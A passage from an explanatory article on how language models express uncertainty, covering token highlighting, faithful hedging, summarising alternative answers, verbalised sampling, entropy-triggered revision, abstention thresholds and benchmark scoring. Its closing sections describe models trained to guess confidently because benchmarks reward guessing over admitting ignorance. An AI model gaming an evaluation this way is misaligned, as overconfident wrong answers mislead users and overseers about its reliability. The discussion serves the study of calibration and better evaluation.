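A developer who has the probabilities can highlight the words the model was uncertain about. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). The programmers worked with AI code suggestions in three conditions: with no highlighting, with the least probable tokens highlighted, and with the tokens highlighted that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit.

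Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain text. Highlighting tokens likely to be edited helped programmers work faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred it. This makes sense for code, where a variable name may be improbable only because many names would work, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong operator.

For *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) ran online experiments in which participants researched and compared products using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model were faster and about as accurate when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants answers colour-coded to show the model's confidence. These participants noticed wrong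 information much more often and made better decisions, with little change in most other measures.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone comparing products needs a few particular facts and can see from the colouring exactly which figures to look up. A programmer sees marks all over a text in which most improbable tokens are harmless. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, and the software highlights half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. It highlights 10 wrong tokens and 98 right ones, so only about one highlighted token in eleven is an error, and a reader would soon learn to ignore the highlighting.

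### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Most people see uncertainty expressed in phrases such as "I'm not sure" rather than in coloured tokens. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such phrases on 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

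Hedging helps only if it appears on the right answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They gave each assertion a score for decisiveness, from 0 to 1, and compared it with the model's confidence, which they estimated by asking the question again and checking how many of the new answers contradicted the first. For an answer with one assertion,

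faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model answers "Canberra" without hedging but only 60% of its other answers agree, its faithfulness score is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. Adding "probably" could raise the score without changing the answer.

The models in the study, from the Gemini and GPT families, usually answered decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. Prompts that asked for hedging produced more hedges, but these matched the models' confidence poorly. *MetaFaith*, a 2025 study by Liu, Yona and colleagues, tested more models and methods and again found that ordinary prompts helped only slightly. Some techniques for making confidence match accuracy made the hedges less faithful. The researchers also wrote prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking, which improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

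Faithfulness and calibration can conflict because faithfulness compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty, while calibration compares it with how often such claims are true. If a model repeats a popular misconception in every sampled answer, a faithful statement would present it without hedging, but a calibrated one would express doubt because the claim is false.

Software can also choose how strongly an answer is hedged. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.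 This method needs a usable confidence score, which is harder to get when a model's probabilities aren't available.

### Summarising the possible answers

"Probably Canberra" still leaves out the other candidates. A fuller answer would be "probably Canberra, though it could be Sydney and there is a small chance of Melbourne". In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues at Apple (2025) devised a measure of the same name and tested whether models can write such summaries.

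The measure checks whether a summary contains the same information as a set of sampled answers. The researchers hide a word in one of the sampled answers, such as "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra". A second language model then predicts the hidden word twice, once from the summary and once from the samples. If the samples are 60% Canberra, 30% Sydney and 10% Melbourne, a summary that says only "Canberra" leads to a different prediction than the samples do, while one that gives all three cities with suitable weights leads to nearly the same prediction. The score is the distance between the two predicted distributions, averaged over many hidden words, so a lower score is better. In tests with deliberately altered summaries and with human judges, the measure detected even small departures from the samples.

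Models could not faithfully summarise the range of answers they might give on their own, even when researchers asked them to reason about the possibilities or fine-tuned them for the task. They often listed alternatives, but these did not match what they would have answered. They succeeded when the researchers first sampled several answers and put them in the prompt for the model to summarise.

A model may still hold some information about its likely answers even when it can't write that information down. The small component that Nakkiran and colleagues trained could predict some base models' distributions of answers from the question alone, at least when the models answered without reasoning. For now, the dependable way to get a summary of the alternatives is to sample extra answers, which also works with closed models because it needs only text.

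### Verbalised sampling

A cheaper idea is to have the model write several answers and their probabilities in one reply. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes this to restore the variety that post-training removes. Its explanation starts with the people who rate responses for training, who tend to prefer familiar text. The paper models the reward as

reward = true quality + α log p_base(y | x) + noise

where p_base is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and examined how the ratings for helpfulness varied with the responses' probabilities. They found α = 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters favoured typical text even when correctness was equal.

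If training also penalises moving away from the base model, with strength β, the best distribution is

p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as dividing the base model's log-probabilities by a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the probabilities become 69% and 31%. If α is five times β, γ is 6 and they become 92% and 8%, so the model will tell the first joke almost every time even though nobody thought it was better.

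A language model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke. If it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it should give the most typical *set* of jokes, which contains several kinds. In creative writing, asking this way increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. It did not reduce factual accuracy, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

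The written probabilities are harder to interpret. In the paper's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same joke, about a mugging, every time. When asked for five jokes with probabilities, it lists five others, whose probabilities add up to 0.62. A reader who took this list to show what the model would normally say would be wrong about its most common answer.

The method targets the broader distribution learned in pretraining rather than the post-trained model's habits. That could be useful for factual questions, where base models are often better calibrated. But a more varied list is not necessarily better calibrated. A model that always added three plausible alternatives would seem as doubtful about the capital of France as about an obscure birthday. The written probabilities need checking against correct answers, like any other stated confidence.

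### Revising uncertain answers

A system can also respond to uncertainty without telling the reader about it. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, had GPT-4.1 mini revise an answer once if any of these conditions held:

- Its perplexity was above 1.4.
- Any token's entropy, computed from the top alternatives, was above 1.5 in natural-log units (2.16 bits).
- Three or more tokens had a probability below 0.5.

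For the revision, the model received its first answer and a report listing the uncertain tokens, their most probable alternatives, and three tokens of context on each side. The system revised 31% of answers. Human raters scored the quality of the results at 94.7% of a reasoning model's, compared with 78.3% for the small model's first answers. The system cost about a third as much as the reasoning model.

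The researchers removed parts of the system to see what contributed to the gain. Quality was 87.3% with perplexity as the only trigger, probably because a single uncertain token barely affects the average over a long answer. Quality fell by 4.9 points when the report flagged the uncertain tokens without listing the alternatives, and by 2.3 when it left out the context. Most of the improvement therefore remained without the alternatives, and some of it may come from giving the model a second attempt. The researchers work for the company that developed the method and tested it mainly on a hand-picked set of technical and open-ended questions, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks.

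The triggers also have the weaknesses of token-level scores. Long answers are more likely to set off a revision because they have more chances to contain three improbable tokens. A choice between words with similar meanings can also set one off. In an example from the paper, the next word in a forecast about artificial general intelligence is "likely" (28%), "unlikely" (25%), "possible" (20%), "uncertain" (15%) or "improbable" (12%). The entropy is 2.26 bits, which triggers a revision. But "unlikely" and "improbable" mean nearly the same, and counting them as one option lowers the entropy to 1.92 bits, below the threshold.

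This loop cannot run on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.x, which do not return the log-probabilities it needs. A developer could use disagreement among several samples as the trigger instead, but generating the extra samples would use up part of the saving.

### When an answer is worth giving

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is "I don't know". Whether it is depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

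p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets k/(1 + k) = t and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.7 | Expected score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

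If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so someone who is 70% confident should not answer.

The rule works only if p is the real chance of being right. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will answer at the 0.9 threshold and lose an average of 1 point per question (0.8 − 9 × 0.2), instead of scoring 0 by declining. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm where errors are penalized most heavily.

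### Why a calibrated model that always answers makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that declining to answer is sometimes the only way for a calibrated model to avoid falsehoods. The theorem is about arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, so it does not depend on models learning falsehoods from the internet.

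The first step is to estimate how often a new text will contain a fact that was absent from the training data. By the Good–Turing method described earlier, if 20% of the facts in a large sample occurred only once, about 20% of further observations will be facts that the sample didn't include. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements of this kind that it has never seen.

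But the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. As with Kalai's birthday, the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The rate of false statements is therefore at least roughly the share of facts seen exactly once, minus allowances for miscalibration and for chance in the sample.

The number of facts that occurred once indicates how many others are missing from the training data. The model may have memorised the facts that occurred once, so they are not necessarily the ones it must get wrong. The theorem gives no reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or to fail at arithmetic, which follows rules.

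The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it does not show that falsehoods are unavoidable for every system. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it is not calibrated as a model of text, because people seldom write "I don't know" in documents. This example supports Wagner and Abend's objection to the calibration assumption. The theorem describes the pressure on a base model to produce falsehoods, which post-training could reduce by teaching the model to abstain.

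### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to do this because the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as in the first row of the threshold table. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best.

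OpenAI's announcement of the paper illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, its test of obscure facts. The last three columns apply the penalties derived above to the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

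The older model, o4-mini, wins on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With any penalty above 0.04, it loses.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing benchmarks state a threshold in their instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", together with the matching penalty. Stating the penalty matters because when to abstain depends on it, and the models in the table were not told of one. A model should also answer more questions at a threshold of 50% than at 90%.

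A penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make a score measure usefulness. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both models in the table once each wrong answer lost a point. In *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow*, a 2025 essay for The Conversation, Wei Xing raised the commercial objection that people used to confident replies might leave a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions. Estimating confidence well also requires extra computation, which Xing considers easier to justify in fields such as medicine or finance, where errors are expensive.

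Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend adding a calibration score next to accuracy on every leaderboard and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Many benchmarks already have answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so they would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer. The two proposals are compatible, but they reward different things. A separate column doesn't change the accuracy ranking, so developers who care only about that ranking would still benefit from training models to guess.

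Evaluation practice changed somewhat in 2026. In January, the testing company Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test released two months earlier, to its main index of model intelligence. The test's headline score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and none for declining, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When the test was released, only three models scored above zero; the others gave more wrong answers than right ones. Developers' own reports have been slower to change, and the recent ones mentioned earlier still leave out calibration.
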